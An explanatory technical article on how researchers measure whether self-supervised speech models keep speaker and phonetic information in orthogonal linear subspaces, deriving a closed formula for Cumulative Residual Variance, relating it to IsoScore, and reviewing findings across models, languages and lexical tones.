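# Measuring whether neural networks keep two kinds of information in separate linear subspaces

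## What does it mean for a network to keep two kinds of information in separate subspaces?

A neural network converts its input into a list of numbers at each layer. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and changing the input can move the point. Suppose that two recordings differ only in who is speaking, and two others differ only in which sound the speaker makes. If the first difference moves the point at right angles to the second, for all speakers and sounds, the network keeps the two kinds of information in orthogonal subspaces.

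Researchers have pursued this question furthest in models of speech. *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces* (Liu, Tang and Goldwater, 2023) compares the speaker and phonetic directions in two types of model. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (Mohamed, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes Cumulative Residual Variance (CRV), which summarizes the comparison in one number. The geometry is not specific to sound, and *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) applies similar methods to gender and profession in the text model BERT.

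### From a slice of sound to a vector

A speech model divides a recording into short slices, or frames, one every 10 or 20 milliseconds, and computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each. The vector that one layer produces for one frame is called a frame representation. It has 512 numbers in CPC-big, which Liu and colleagues analysed, and 768 in the standard-size versions of the newer models wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. The individual numbers have no assigned meaning, unlike those in a spectrogram, which each give the energy in one fixed band of frequencies. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* that, in a speech model's early layers, similarity of sound shows up in the angle between vectors and not on any fixed axis. Researchers therefore have to find the directions that carry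 information about the speaker.

Each frame has two labels: its speaker and its phone, a speech sound category such as the vowel in "see". The corpus records the speaker, and software identifies the phone by aligning the transcript with the audio. The English studies use about 39 phones, leaving out silence and noise.

Linear classifiers can recover both the speaker and the phone from the same vector. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) trained a network without labels on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, a corpus of English audiobook recordings. They then froze the network and fitted linear classifiers to its frame representations, each a vector of 256 numbers. The classifiers identified the correct speaker out of 251 for 97.4% of frames and the correct phone out of 41 for 64.6%. With random, untrained weights in the same architecture,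 the accuracies were 1.87% and 27.6%.

A frame's vector can carry information from well beyond its own slice of audio. Ten milliseconds of sound would hardly identify one voice among 251, but the vector does better because it also summarises the preceding audio, slightly more than a second of it in this model. In wav2vec 2.0, each vector can include information from the entire recording, both before and after the frame. Choi and colleagues found that the vector for the middle frame of a phone also carries information about the phones on either side.

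The classifier in this experiment is a probe, a simple classifier trained on frozen representations to test what can be read from them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its limits. For each class, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector plus a constant, then picks the class with the highest total. If some choice of weights tells the classes apart, the classes are linearly separable. Researchers keep probes simple because a large probe may learn the task by itself, and a high score is then weak evidence about the representation (*On the data requirements of probing*, 2022). But a linear probe can miss information. When van den Oord and colleagues gave their phone probe one hidden layer, accuracy rose from 64.6% to 72.5%.

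### How the models learn

All of these models are self-supervised, so they learn from the audio itself, without transcripts or speaker labels. In one family, the model predicts future frames from past ones. In contrastive predictive coding (CPC; van den Oord and colleagues), the model picks the true future frame from a set that includes decoys. In autoregressive predictive coding (APC), proposed by Chung, Hsu and colleagues (2019) in *An Unsupervised Autoregressive Model for Speech Representation Learning*, the model outputs the spectrum of a frame a few steps ahead, so that it can't rely only on the smoothness of the signal.

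The other family of models is trained to fill in gaps. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) blanks out about half of the time steps, and the model must identify the correct sound unit for each gap among 100 distractors. *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) instead trains the model to predict which cluster each blanked-out frame belongs to. A clustering algorithm supplies the labels, at first from conventional acoustic features and later from the model's own middle layers. *WavLM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) keeps HuBERT's task but mixes noise or a second voice into some recordings, so the model has to follow the main speaker. One aim of this change was to preserve speaker identity.

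None of the objectives uses speaker labels, and some do little to reward encoding the speaker. The decoys for CPC-big, for example, come from the same speaker as the true frame, so recognising the voice does not help to reject them. Yet Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe on single frames of CPC-big misidentified the speaker, out of 40, only 0.45% of the time, compared with 25.18% for the phone. They did not establish how the model comes to encode the speaker.

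Each layer of these models produces its own representation of the same frame, so a statement about subspaces in a model is always about one layer. Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM begin with seven convolutional blocks, which process about 25 milliseconds of waveform at a time, followed by 12 transformer blocks, which combine information across the recording. The information a probe can extract changes from layer to layer. Chung and colleagues found speaker information easier to extract from the lower layers of APC and phonetic content stronger in the upper ones. In *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025) probed wav2vec 2.0 models trained on English, French, Mandarin and Vietnamese. Speaker accuracy was highest around layers 2 to 4, while phone accuracy peaked in the middle layers.

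### Centroids and principal directions

To find the directions along which speakers differ, Liu and colleagues first compute a centroid for each speaker, which is the mean of all that speaker's frame representations. Over several minutes of speech, most speakers use nearly all the phones in roughly similar proportions, so differences between phones largely cancel in the centroid and what is typical of the voice remains. Averaging all frames of one phone over many speakers largely cancels the differences between speakers and leaves what is typical of the phone. The part of LibriSpeech that Liu and colleagues used has 40 speakers with eight minutes each. Averaging reduces several hundred thousand frames or more to two tables, one with 40 speaker centroids and one with 39 phone centroids, where each row has 512 numbers for CPC-big. When they analysed the raw frames instead, no clear pattern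 emerged.

The next step is principal component analysis (PCA), which sorts directions by variance. The variance of a set of points is their average squared distance from their mean. The first principal direction is the one along which the points vary most. Each later one is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and PCA continues until no variance is left.

In an invented two-dimensional example, four speaker centroids lie at (3, 4), (−3, −4), (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). Their mean is (0, 0) and their squared distances from it are 25, 25, 1 and 1, so their variance is 52/4 = 13. The two far points lie along the leading principal direction, v = (0.6, 0.8), which accounts for 50/4 = 12.5 of the 13, or 96%. The perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), accounts for the other 0.5.

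In a real model, the speaker subspace is the set of all points one can reach by adding multiples of the principal directions of the speaker centroids. The phone subspace comes from the phone centroids in the same way. Forty centroids yield at most 40 directions, so each subspace takes up a small part of a space of 512 or 768 dimensions. An analyst may also keep only the leading directions, as Gubian and colleagues did when they used the top 35 to compare phones with speakers.

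Two subspaces are orthogonal when every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other. A vertical pole is orthogonal to the floor in this sense. A wall meets the floor at a right angle but isn't orthogonal to it, because they share the line where they meet, and a direction cannot be perpendicular to itself. Subspaces estimated from real data are never exactly orthogonal, so the studies measure how close to orthogonal they are.

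### Collapsing a direction

Once a direction is known, simple arithmetic takes it out. For a vector z and a direction v of length 1, the formula is

z' = z − (z·v)v

where z·v, the dot product, multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It measures how far z extends along v. Subtracting that amount of v leaves a vector perpendicular to v. Liu and colleagues call this collapsing the direction, and one can repeat it for as many principal directions as one likes.

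Let v = (0.6, 0.8) again, now as the direction in which speakers differ, and let z = (2, 1) be a frame representation. Then z·v = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so collapsing z along v gives z' = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), and z'·v = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Suppose a second speaker produces the same phone with the frame representation (5, 5), which lies 5 units from z along v. Its dot product with v is 7, and collapsing it gives (5, 5) − (4.2, 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6), the same point as before, so the difference between the speakers is gone.

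Collapsing shortens the difference between two phones unless that difference is at a right angle to v. Suppose the original speaker's frame for another phone is (6, −2), which is 5 units from z at a right angle to v. Collapsing moves it to (4.8, −3.6), still 5 units from z'. If the frame were at (7, 1) instead, also 5 units from z but not at a right angle to v, collapsing would move it to (4, −3), only 4 units from z'. The distance shrinks because collapsing removes the part of the phonetic difference that lies along the speaker direction.

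### Three claims that are easily run together

Naowarat and colleagues observe that studies have made different assumptions, often without stating them, about what it means for a network to "represent" speakers in a subspace.

One claim is that a label is decodable, meaning that a linear classifier can predict it from the frame representation, or from the part of that representation that lies in some subspace. The evidence is the classifier's accuracy on held-out frames. The claim can be made about a single label.

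Orthogonality is a relation between two labels, here speaker and phone, and it holds when their subspaces are at right angles. Liu et al. and Mohamed et al. test for it by comparing principal directions, without using a classifier.

A claim about use means that later layers, or the output, depend on what lies in the subspace, so altering the frame representation there would change what the network does. Testing this requires intervening on the network while it runs. Naowarat and colleagues point to a causal framework of this sort for large language models, but note that it relies on properties of text generation that speech models and masked language models lack.

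Decodability, orthogonality and use are different properties, so each needs its own test. The wording in the literature can blur these distinctions. For example, *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2026) studies properties such as a speaker's gender and whether the speaker is native. It takes orthogonal principal components to imply that the model stores the two kinds of information along orthogonal dimensions, but the calculation compares only the directions in which class averages differ.

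### Why the arrangement matters

Before Liu and colleagues' paper, probing studies had mapped in some detail which layers contain which properties of speech. Mohamed and colleagues object that such results reveal little about how the information is represented, beyond the fact that the classes are separable. In the two-dimensional example, a linear probe could tell the two phones apart whether the second was at (6, −2) or (7, 1). But removing the speaker direction would shorten the distance between them by a fifth in one case and not at all in the other, and only the geometry shows this difference.

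That difference matters in practice because people often want to remove one kind of information and keep another. For example, a speech recogniser should identify the same word regardless of who says it. Liu and colleagues suggest that if the speaker and phonetic subspaces are orthogonal, collapsing the speaker subspace should remove speaker information and leave phonetic information as easy to extract as before. Their procedure needs speaker labels but no transcripts. For text, Naowarat and colleagues revisit an earlier attempt to reduce gender bias in a profession classifier by erasing gender from BERT's vectors, which is useful only if the vectors retain information about profession.

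*Language Orthogonalization of Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-lingual Parkinson's Detection* (2026) describes a method for keeping signs of the disease separate from the language a patient speaks. The method subtracts from each speaker's representation a component predicted for that speaker. Before the subtraction, a classifier could tell which of three languages was spoken almost without error, scoring 0.99 for healthy speakers and 0.98 for people with Parkinson's disease. Afterwards the scores were 0.47 and 0.62, where guessing gives 0.33. The subtraction removed much of the language information, but more of it remained for the patients than for the healthy speakers.

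## How is residual variance measured after a projection?

### One cosine for every pair of directions

Before CRV existed, Liu and colleagues compared the two subspaces by measuring the angle between each speaker direction and each phone direction. The dot product of two directions of length 1 equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for a right angle and 1 or −1 when both lie along the same line. PCA chooses the sign of each direction arbitrarily, so Liu and colleagues used the absolute value of the dot product. With 40 speaker directions and 39 phone directions, this gives a matrix of 1,560 numbers between 0 and 1, all of which are 0 if the subspaces are orthogonal.

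Mohamed and colleagues point out two faults in this method. The first is that the matrix is hard to reduce to a single number, because the overall degree of orthogonality depends on every pair of directions. Liu and colleagues had measured the cosine between each of the top 20 speaker directions in CPC-big and its most closely aligned phone direction. These cosines averaged 0.13, and the largest was 0.26. Such a summary can miss many small alignments that add up. The squared cosine between two directions gives the share of one's squared length that lies along the other, so a cosine of 0.26 corresponds to only 7%. But a speaker direction with a cosine of 0.26 to each of 14 phone directions would have 95% of its squared length inside the phone subspace, and its largest cosine would still be 0.26.

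The second fault is that the matrix does not account for variance. A given cosine looks the same in the matrix whether it is between the leading speaker and phone directions, where it affects a large part of what distinguishes speakers and phones, or between the thirtieth directions, where it affects almost nothing. Mohamed and colleagues found this problem when comparing an untrained CPC-big with log Mel features, a conventional description of each frame by its energy in 40 frequency bands. The untrained network is less orthogonal once variance is taken into account, because its first two speaker directions are very strongly aligned with its first two phone directions. The matrix suggests the opposite because the log Mel features have more aligned pairs.

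### From the matrix to a curve

In *Analyzing self-supervised speech representations*, a talk on this work, Liu uses the cosines alongside a test of whether phonetic information survives when the speaker subspace is collapsed. CRV takes its collapsing operation from that test but measures how much the phone centroids still vary, whereas the earlier work measured how well phones could be told apart.

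On their conference poster, Mohamed and colleagues set out the calculation as a loop. With the preparation included, it has five steps:

1. Compute the speaker centroids, X, and the phone centroids, Y.
2. Run PCA on X to get the speaker directions v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on, and the share of X's variance that each one carries.
3. Collapse v₁ in Y and record how much of Y's original variance remains.
4. Collapse v₂ in the result, then v₃, and continue to the last speaker direction, recording the remaining variance each time.
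5. Plot the variance left in Y against the share of X's variance removed so far, and take the area under the curve.

The area is the CRV of Y with respect to X, written Y\X. Y is the data whose variance is measured, and X is the data that supplies the directions to remove. For example, Ph\Spk is the CRV of phones with the speaker directions removed, and Spk\Ph is the CRV of speakers with the phone directions removed.

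The calculation uses only the centroids, so each phone has equal weight, however many frames it has. The average position of the centroids doesn't affect the result, because variance depends only on distances from the mean.

Mohamed and colleagues define the curve as a step function. Its height at a point x on the horizontal axis is the variance left in Y after collapsing the fewest leading directions of X that together remove at least a share x of X's variance. If v₁ carries 60% of the speaker variance, the height is the same for every x from just above 0 to 0.6. The curve then drops, if at all, to the level left after collapsing v₂ as well.

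### A formula for the area

Mohamed and colleagues describe the area in words but give no formula. The formula derived below from their definition makes the measure's behaviour easier to see.

Let pⱼ be the share of X's variance on its j-th principal direction, and let aⱼ be the share of Y's variance along that same direction. The principal directions of X are perpendicular to each other, so collapsing one of them leaves Y's variance along the others unchanged. After m collapses, the variance left in Y is therefore

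1 − (a₁ + a₂ + ... + aₘ)

The m-th step of the staircase has this height and the width pₘ. The area is the sum of width times height over all the steps. Since the widths add up to 1, the area equals 1 minus everything that the collapses have taken away. The loss a₁ lowers every step from the first onward, a combined width of p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + ..., which is 1. The loss a₂ lowers every step from the second onward, a combined width of p₂ + p₃ + ..., and so on. With tⱼ = pⱼ + pⱼ₊₁ + ... for the combined width from step j to the end,

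CRV(Y\X) = 1 − (a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ + a₃t₃ + ...)

The weight tⱼ is 1 for the leading direction of X and shrinks towards the last, so Y's variance counts in full along X's leading direction and very little along X's weakest.

The formula also connects CRV with the cosine matrix. Let qᵢ be the share of Y's variance on Y's own i-th principal direction, and cᵢⱼ the cosine between that direction and the j-th direction of X. Then aⱼ is the sum of qᵢcᵢⱼ² over all the directions of Y, and

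CRV(Y\X) = 1 − (the sum of qᵢ tⱼ cᵢⱼ² over all pairs i, j)

CRV is thus 1 minus a weighted sum of the squared entries in Liu and colleagues' matrix. The sum includes every pair of directions, which fixes the first fault, and its weights come from the variances, which fixes the second. Because the cosines are squared, small ones affect CRV less than a plot of the matrix suggests. For example, if a phone direction carries 20% of the phone variance and has a cosine of 0.5 with the leading speaker direction, and there is no other overlap, CRV is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.95.

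### Worked examples

Suppose e1, e2, e3 and so on are perpendicular directions, and X has 60% of its variance on e1, 30% on e2 and 10% on e3. The weights are then t₁ = 1, t₂ = 0.4 and t₃ = 0.1. Let Y have 50% of its variance on e4, 30% on e5 and 20% on e1, so the two datasets overlap only on e1.

We compute Y\X by collapsing the directions of X. Collapsing the first, e1, removes 20% of Y's variance. Collapsing the other two removes none, because Y does not vary along them. The curve is therefore flat at 0.8, and the area under it is 0.80. The formula also gives 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.80.

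To get X\Y, we collapse the directions of Y in order of their variance (e4, e5, then e1). Collapsing the first two removes 80% of Y's variance and leaves X unchanged. Collapsing e1 removes the remaining 20% of Y's variance and 60% of X's. The area is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88.

The two values differ because the overlap is on X's most important direction but on Y's least important one. CRV always treats its two datasets differently. It uses each direction's rank by variance in the dataset that supplies the directions, along with the total variance from that rank onward. For the dataset being measured, it uses only the share of variance along each direction. Mohamed and colleagues compare this asymmetry to KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which also changes when the two distributions are swapped. They suggest adding Y\X and X\Y to get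 a symmetric measure. In the example, the sum is 1.68 out of a possible 2.

If Y's 20% moves from e1 to e3, exactly one pair of directions still coincides, and the cosine matrix still has a single 1 among zeros, in a different place. But e3 is X's weakest direction, with a weight of 0.1, so the loss is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and Y\X rises from 0.80 to 0.98.

The table below adds two cases in which Y varies along the same three directions as X. The last column gives the curve's height at its right-hand end, where all the directions of X have been projected out.

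| Y's variance | Y\X | X\Y | Y's variance left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on e4, 0.3 on e5, 0.2 on e1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 on e4, 0.3 on e5, 0.2 on e3 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 on e1, 0.3 on e2, 0.6 on e3 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 0.6 on e1, 0.3 on e2, 0.1 on e3 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |

In the third row, the two subspaces are identical, yet Y\X is 0.72. The first collapse removes 60% of X's variance but only 10% of Y's, so the curve stays at 0.9 for the first 0.6 of its width. It then drops to 0.6 for the next 0.3 and to 0 for the last 0.1. The area under the curve is 0.54 + 0.18 + 0 = 0.72.

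### What the ends of the scale mean

A CRV of exactly 1 means that Y has no variance along any direction in which X varies, so the subspaces are strictly orthogonal. Gubian and colleagues note that a value near 0 requires Y to have most of its variance on one direction, and that direction to be closely aligned with the leading direction of X. This agrees with the formula, in which the loss can equal 1 only if all of Y's variance has the weight t₁ and therefore lies on v₁.

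Centroids of 39 phones are unlikely to meet this condition, since they differ in many ways. For fixed variances, Y\X is lowest when Y's first direction coincides with X's first, Y's second with X's second, and so on. This minimum is 0.27 in the last row of the table, and it rises as the variance spreads out. If the variance of X and the variance of Y are each spread evenly over the same n directions, the value is 0.5 − 1/(2n), which is 0.49 for 38 directions. Two kinds of information that occupy exactly the same subspace can therefore score almost 0.5, so that score does not mean they are "half orthogonal".

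Identical subspaces can also score much higher. Let X have variance shares of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 on three directions, and Y have 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98 on the same three. Then Y\X is 0.98, because the measure weights directions by variance and nearly all of X's variance lies along a direction in which Y hardly varies. This is often what matters, since removing only X's leading direction would remove 98% of X's variance and 1% of Y's. But the subspaces are not orthogonal, and removing all three directions would remove all of Y's variance.

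The height at the right-hand end of the curve distinguishes these cases. It is the share of Y's variance that lies outside X's subspace, and it is 0 whenever Y's subspace lies within X's. The CRV averages the curve's height over all the stopping points, weighting each by the width of its step. Because the curve never rises, the CRV is always at least as large as the final height and often larger. In the second row of the table, the CRV is 0.98, yet collapsing the whole of X's subspace removes a fifth of Y's variance. The final height is therefore the better guide for anyone who intends to remove every speaker direction, as Liu and colleagues did in one of their experiments.

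If X has the same variance on two directions, PCA can put either of them first, and the order can change the CRV. Suppose X has half its variance on each of two directions and all of Y's variance lies on one of them. Then Y\X is 0 if that direction comes first and 0.5 if it comes second. Exact ties are improbable in real data, but near ties are common among the weaker directions, and a small change in the recordings can reverse their order. This has little effect on the CRV, because swapping two neighbouring directions with about the same variance changes it by no more than the share of X's variance that each carries.

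The other is the number of directions kept. Leaving out directions that carry 1% of X's variance changes the CRV by at most 0.01, whether or not one rescales the remaining shares to add up to 1. The final height can change by more, because Y may have substantial variance along the weak directions of X.

### The CRV of a dataset with itself

Mohamed and colleagues also apply the measure to a single dataset, by collapsing the directions of Y in Y itself. They call the result self-CRV, written Y\Y. It measures isotropy, the degree to which variance is spread equally over all directions, not orthogonality between two kinds of information. If a few directions hold most of the variance, the first collapses remove most of it, so the curve falls steeply and the area is small.

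In this case aⱼ equals pⱼ, and the formula simplifies. The sum p₁t₁ + p₂t₂ + ... contains the square of every share once and the product of every two different shares once. The shares add up to 1, so the square of their sum is also 1, and that square contains each squared share once and each product twice. Writing Q for the sum of the squared shares, p₁² + p₂² + ..., one gets

self-CRV = (1 − Q)/2

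For shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, Q is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46 and the self-CRV is 0.27, as in the last row of the table. Q is never 0, so self-CRV is always below 0.5. For n directions, Q is smallest when the shares are equal, and it is then 1/n. The 39 phone centroids vary along at most 38 directions once their mean is subtracted, so their maximum self-CRV is 0.49. A self-CRV of 0.45 is close to that maximum, whereas a Ph\Spk of 0.45 would be very low, even though both come from the same procedure.

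The formula also shows that the area must have been computed under a staircase. The poster mentions only "the area under the curve", which many numerical libraries compute by joining the points with straight lines (the trapezoidal rule). For self-CRV, each collapse removes the same amount on both axes, so all the points lie on the line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and the trapezoidal rule would give exactly 0.5 for every dataset. Mohamed and colleagues report self-CRVs that differ clearly between trained and untrained models, which fits the staircase in their written definition and rules out straight lines drawn from (0, 1). The choice also matters when the two datasets differ. In the first worked example, Y\X is 0.80 with the staircase but would be 0.86 with straight lines. CRVs from different implementations are comparable only if both use the same rule.

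### Why self-CRV and IsoScore always agree

Mohamed and colleagues compared self-CRV with IsoScore, a measure of isotropy that Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) developed for word vectors. Rudman and colleagues showed that a common earlier measure, the average cosine between randomly chosen pairs of vectors, depends heavily on the mean of the data, although isotropy depends only on the variances. IsoScore is 0 when all the variance lies on one line and 1 when it is equal in every direction. When k out of n dimensions carry equal variance and the rest carry none, IsoScore is (k − 1)/(n − 1), so in nine dimensions it rises by 0.125 with each additional dimension used.

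Mohamed and colleagues multiplied IsoScore by the number of dimensions in the model and found that the result had a rank correlation of 1 with self-CRV. Rank correlation compares only the order of the values, so the two measures put all the cases in the same order. Whether this agreement is evidence that self-CRV is a sound measure of isotropy depends on how IsoScore works.

Rudman and colleagues begin with the list of variances along the n principal directions. They rescale this list, treated as a vector, to the length √n, and then measure its distance from the vector (1, 1, ..., 1), which represents equal variance everywhere. Dividing the distance by its largest possible value, √(2(n − √n)), gives what they call the isotropy defect, δ. They convert it into a number of dimensions used,

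k = (n − δ²(n − √n))²/n

and finally rescale k to run from 0 to 1, which gives (k − 1)/(n − 1).

Most of this cancels. Let S be the sum of the rescaled variances. Both vectors have the squared length n, so the squared distance between them is 2n − 2S, and δ² is (n − S)/(n − √n). Putting this into the formula for k leaves k = S²/n. Before rescaling, the variances are proportional to the shares pⱼ, which add up to 1 and form a vector of length √Q. Hence S = √n/√Q and

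k = 1/Q, so IsoScore = (1/Q − 1)/(n − 1)

Rudman and colleagues do not write the score in this form, but their examples are consistent with it. For points in two dimensions with variances of 3 and 1, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so Q is 0.625 and k is 1.6, while they report 1.6105. For variances of 75 and 1, the formula gives 1.027 and they report 1.0281. We would expect small differences like these if they estimated the variances from a finite sample of points.

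IsoScore and self-CRV are therefore both functions of Q, and both fall as Q rises, so they always rank two datasets of equal dimension in the same order of isotropy. Multiplying IsoScore by n extends this almost exactly to spaces of different dimension, since the product is (1/Q − 1) × n/(n − 1). The factor n/(n − 1) is 1.002 for CPC-big, which has 512 dimensions, 1.001 for the models with 768, and 1.026 for the 40 log Mel features, so only nearly tied cases could change places. The rank correlation of 1 thus follows from algebra. It would also hold for random numbers, and it gives no independent support to either measure. The same is true of IsoScore*, a later version for use during training. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023), which introduces IsoScore*, includes a proof that it equals IsoScore unless an extra correction is applied to the estimated variances.

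The quantity 1/Q, known as the participation ratio, was in use long before either score. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) gives it in this form as a measure of how many dimensions a network's activity effectively occupies. If k directions carry equal variance and the others none, the participation ratio is k. If one of those k directions carries less variance than the rest, the ratio is between k − 1 and k, which is why *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) calls it a "softer" count than the number of directions with any variance. It is also easy to compute, because Q is the sum of the squared variances divided by the square of their sum, and both sums are available from the covariance matrix without PCA. Mohamed and colleagues chose IsoScore over self-CRV for large sets of raw frames because it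 was easier to compute, but with the formula (1 − Q)/2 the two are equally easy.

Agreement with a measure that is not a function of Q would have been informative. Mohamed and colleagues mention one such family, based on the entropy of the shares, which measures how evenly they are distributed. The exponential of the entropy is another estimate of the number of dimensions, and it is never smaller than the participation ratio. For example, one dataset might have two shares of 0.5 and another might have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The participation ratio is 2 for the first and 1.92 for the second, so the first scores as more isotropic on both self-CRV and IsoScore. The entropy estimates are 2 and 2.56, which reverses the order, because entropy gives more weight to the three weak directions.

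IsoScore rises in equal steps as a dataset uses more dimensions, whereas self-CRV rises less with each added dimension. Self-CRV is 0 for one dimension, 0.25 for two with equal variance and 0.33 for three, but only 0.45 for ten and 0.475 for twenty. A gap of 0.025 between two layers can therefore mean that one spreads its centroids over twice as many dimensions as the other. Converting self-CRV into a participation ratio, 1/(1 − 2 × self-CRV), makes such differences visible.

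## What has the measure found in speech models?

Researchers who apply CRV to trained speech models consistently report that removing the speaker directions leaves most of the variance among phones intact. The first evidence, from 2023, was cosines from three small networks, and the evidence now includes models pretrained on four languages. Speaker information overlaps somewhat more with lexical tones than with phones. The top layers of some wav2vec 2.0 models also depart from the pattern, and nobody has explained why.

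### The first evidence, from predictive models

Liu and colleagues analysed three networks that learn by predicting future frames. CPC-big learned from 6,000 hours of English audiobooks, CPC-small from 100 hours and their APC model from 360 hours. CPC-small represents each frame with 256 numbers. All three networks use LSTM layers, which read a recording frame by frame and carry information forward from earlier frames. Liu and colleagues took the frame representations from one layer of each network, using speech from the same 19 men and 21 women in LibriSpeech for all three.

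In CPC-big, the average cosine of 0.13 mentioned above means that a typical speaker direction has only about 2% of its squared length along its closest phone direction. Liu and colleagues also computed a centroid for each of the 1,560 speaker-phone combinations and ran PCA on these centroids to find the largest differences when both labels vary at once. Of the top 13 directions in CPC-big, ten line up only with phone directions, the second and third line up with both phone and speaker directions, and the thirteenth lines up only with a speaker direction. CPC-small and APC gave similar patterns.

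Plots of the joint centroids show what some of these directions encode. The first direction has vowels at one end and sounds such as "s" and "ch" at the other, with no visible difference between speakers. The second and third separate men from women, but the phones are also in the same order along them for every speaker.

The two shared directions do not necessarily mean that orthogonality fails. Both resemble the leading speaker direction and the second phone direction, and Liu and colleagues report a cosine of 0.169 between those two. (Their sentence swaps the index numbers of the two directions, apparently by mistake.) If two such directions carry about the same variance, PCA on the joint centroids returns the directions midway between them. One midway direction would have a cosine of 0.76 with both originals, and the other a cosine of 0.64. The joint analysis would then show two shared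 directions even though the speaker and phone directions are 80 degrees apart.

The joint centroids also show that the representations differ much less between speakers than between phones. Phones account for most of the leading directions, even though the dataset has about as many speakers as phones. CRV cannot detect this because it uses only shares of variance, so it would stay the same if the differences between speakers were ten times as large.

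### Six trained models and two untrained ones

The 2023 evidence came from one layer of each network and a single type of training. Mohamed and colleagues used the same 40 speakers and calculated CRV for every layer of six trained models. These were CPC-big, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM, a version of WavLM trained on 96,000 hours of audio instead of 960, and data2vec, which learns to reproduce its own internal representations of audio when part of that audio is hidden. For comparison, they also calculated it for CPC-big and HuBERT with random weights, and for the 40 log Mel features.

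They report high Ph\Spk in all six trained models. They set no threshold for "high", and one would be hard to justify because two identical subspaces can score almost 0.5. Their argument relies instead on comparing scores. Trained CPC-big scores highest, followed by log Mel features, and untrained CPC-big scores lowest. The two subspaces share their leading directions in untrained CPC-big, so training separated those directions.

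The result is less clear for HuBERT. With random weights, its Ph\Spk is still fairly high in the final layers, though lower than in the trained models. Some of HuBERT's orthogonality therefore exists before training, and only the gap between the trained and untrained curves can be credited to training. The same caution applies to wav2vec 2.0, WavLM and data2vec, because Mohamed and colleagues use the untrained HuBERT to represent those models too. Their introduction contrasts the orthogonality of all the trained models with that of the untrained ones, which describes CPC better than HuBERT.

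They do not explain why the untrained value rises with depth. Speaker probes on the untrained models also become more accurate with depth, and they suggest this is because later layers mix in more context and so, in effect, average over the whole utterance.

Training also spreads the centroids more evenly. Self-CRV is high in the trained models for both phones and speakers, but the gap between trained and untrained models is much wider for phones. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that training reorganises phonetic information more than speaker information. This fits the training tasks, which mostly do not reward distinguishing speakers.

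The even spread of the centroids does not extend to the frames themselves. On a random sample of 250,000 frames per layer, IsoScore ranged from near 0 to 0.18, and untrained HuBERT scored about the same as the trained models. In 768 dimensions, a score of 0.18 corresponds to a participation ratio of about 139, so even the most isotropic layer spreads its variance over the equivalent of less than a fifth of its dimensions.

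Naowarat and colleagues use classifiers instead of variances and reach a similar conclusion about trained HuBERT. They find that the phone and speaker subspaces are disentangled, although speaker information is hard to confine to a compact subspace.

### Pretraining in one language and testing in another

All of these models were trained and tested on English. Gubian and colleagues tested five wav2vec 2.0 models, four each pretrained on a different language and one untrained, on speech in five languages. Every test set has 40 speakers reading aloud.

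| Language | Pretraining audio (hours) | Phones in the test | Tones in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 960 | 45 | none |
| French | 7,600 | 39 | none |
| Mandarin | 1,000 | 51 | 4 |
| Vietnamese | 13,000 | 46 | 6 |
| Thai | no model | 38 | 5 |

They measured Ph\Spk at 13 levels of each model: the output of the convolutional blocks and the 12 transformer layers. This gave 325 values, 260 of them from trained models.

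Phones and speakers are largely orthogonal in every trained model and every test language, with little change from layer to layer apart from an irregularity near the top. The value shows no clear relation to the pretraining language, the test language, or whether the two match. English phones and English speakers are about as orthogonal in a model trained only on Vietnamese as in the English model, so the orthogonality can't depend on having learned the test language's phones. In the same study, however, classifiers recognise phones somewhat better from the middle layers on when the languages match.

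The Mandarin corpus appears to have 60 speakers based on its file names, but its documentation lists 40, so some people probably have more than one speaker label. Gubian and colleagues argue that this barely affects CRV, because two centroids for the same voice lie close together and add variance only to the weakest speaker directions.

### Tones overlap more with speakers

Mandarin, Vietnamese and Thai use lexical tones, pitch patterns that distinguish words. Gubian and colleagues computed a centroid for each tone and compared the tone subspace with the other two subspaces.

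Removing the speaker directions leaves much of the variance among tones, but less than it leaves among phones. The trained models are also closer to the untrained one for tones than for phones. Tone\Spk is highest when a model pretrained on a tonal language is tested on speech in the same language. The evidence for this matching effect comes from only two cases, because there is no Thai model. The Vietnamese model was also trained on 13 times as much audio as the Mandarin one, some of it from YouTube.

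Part of the difference between tones and phones may come from the number of classes. Four tones vary along at most three directions, and six tones along at most five, so the leading tone direction usually accounts for a much larger share of the variance than the leading phone direction does. Suppose both have a cosine of 0.5 with the leading speaker direction. If the phone direction accounts for 20% of the phone variance, the CRV is 0.95, as in the earlier example. If the tone direction accounts for 60% of the tone variance, the CRV is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5² = 0.85. A lower Tone\Spk therefore does not by itself mean that the angle between tone and speaker directions is smaller.

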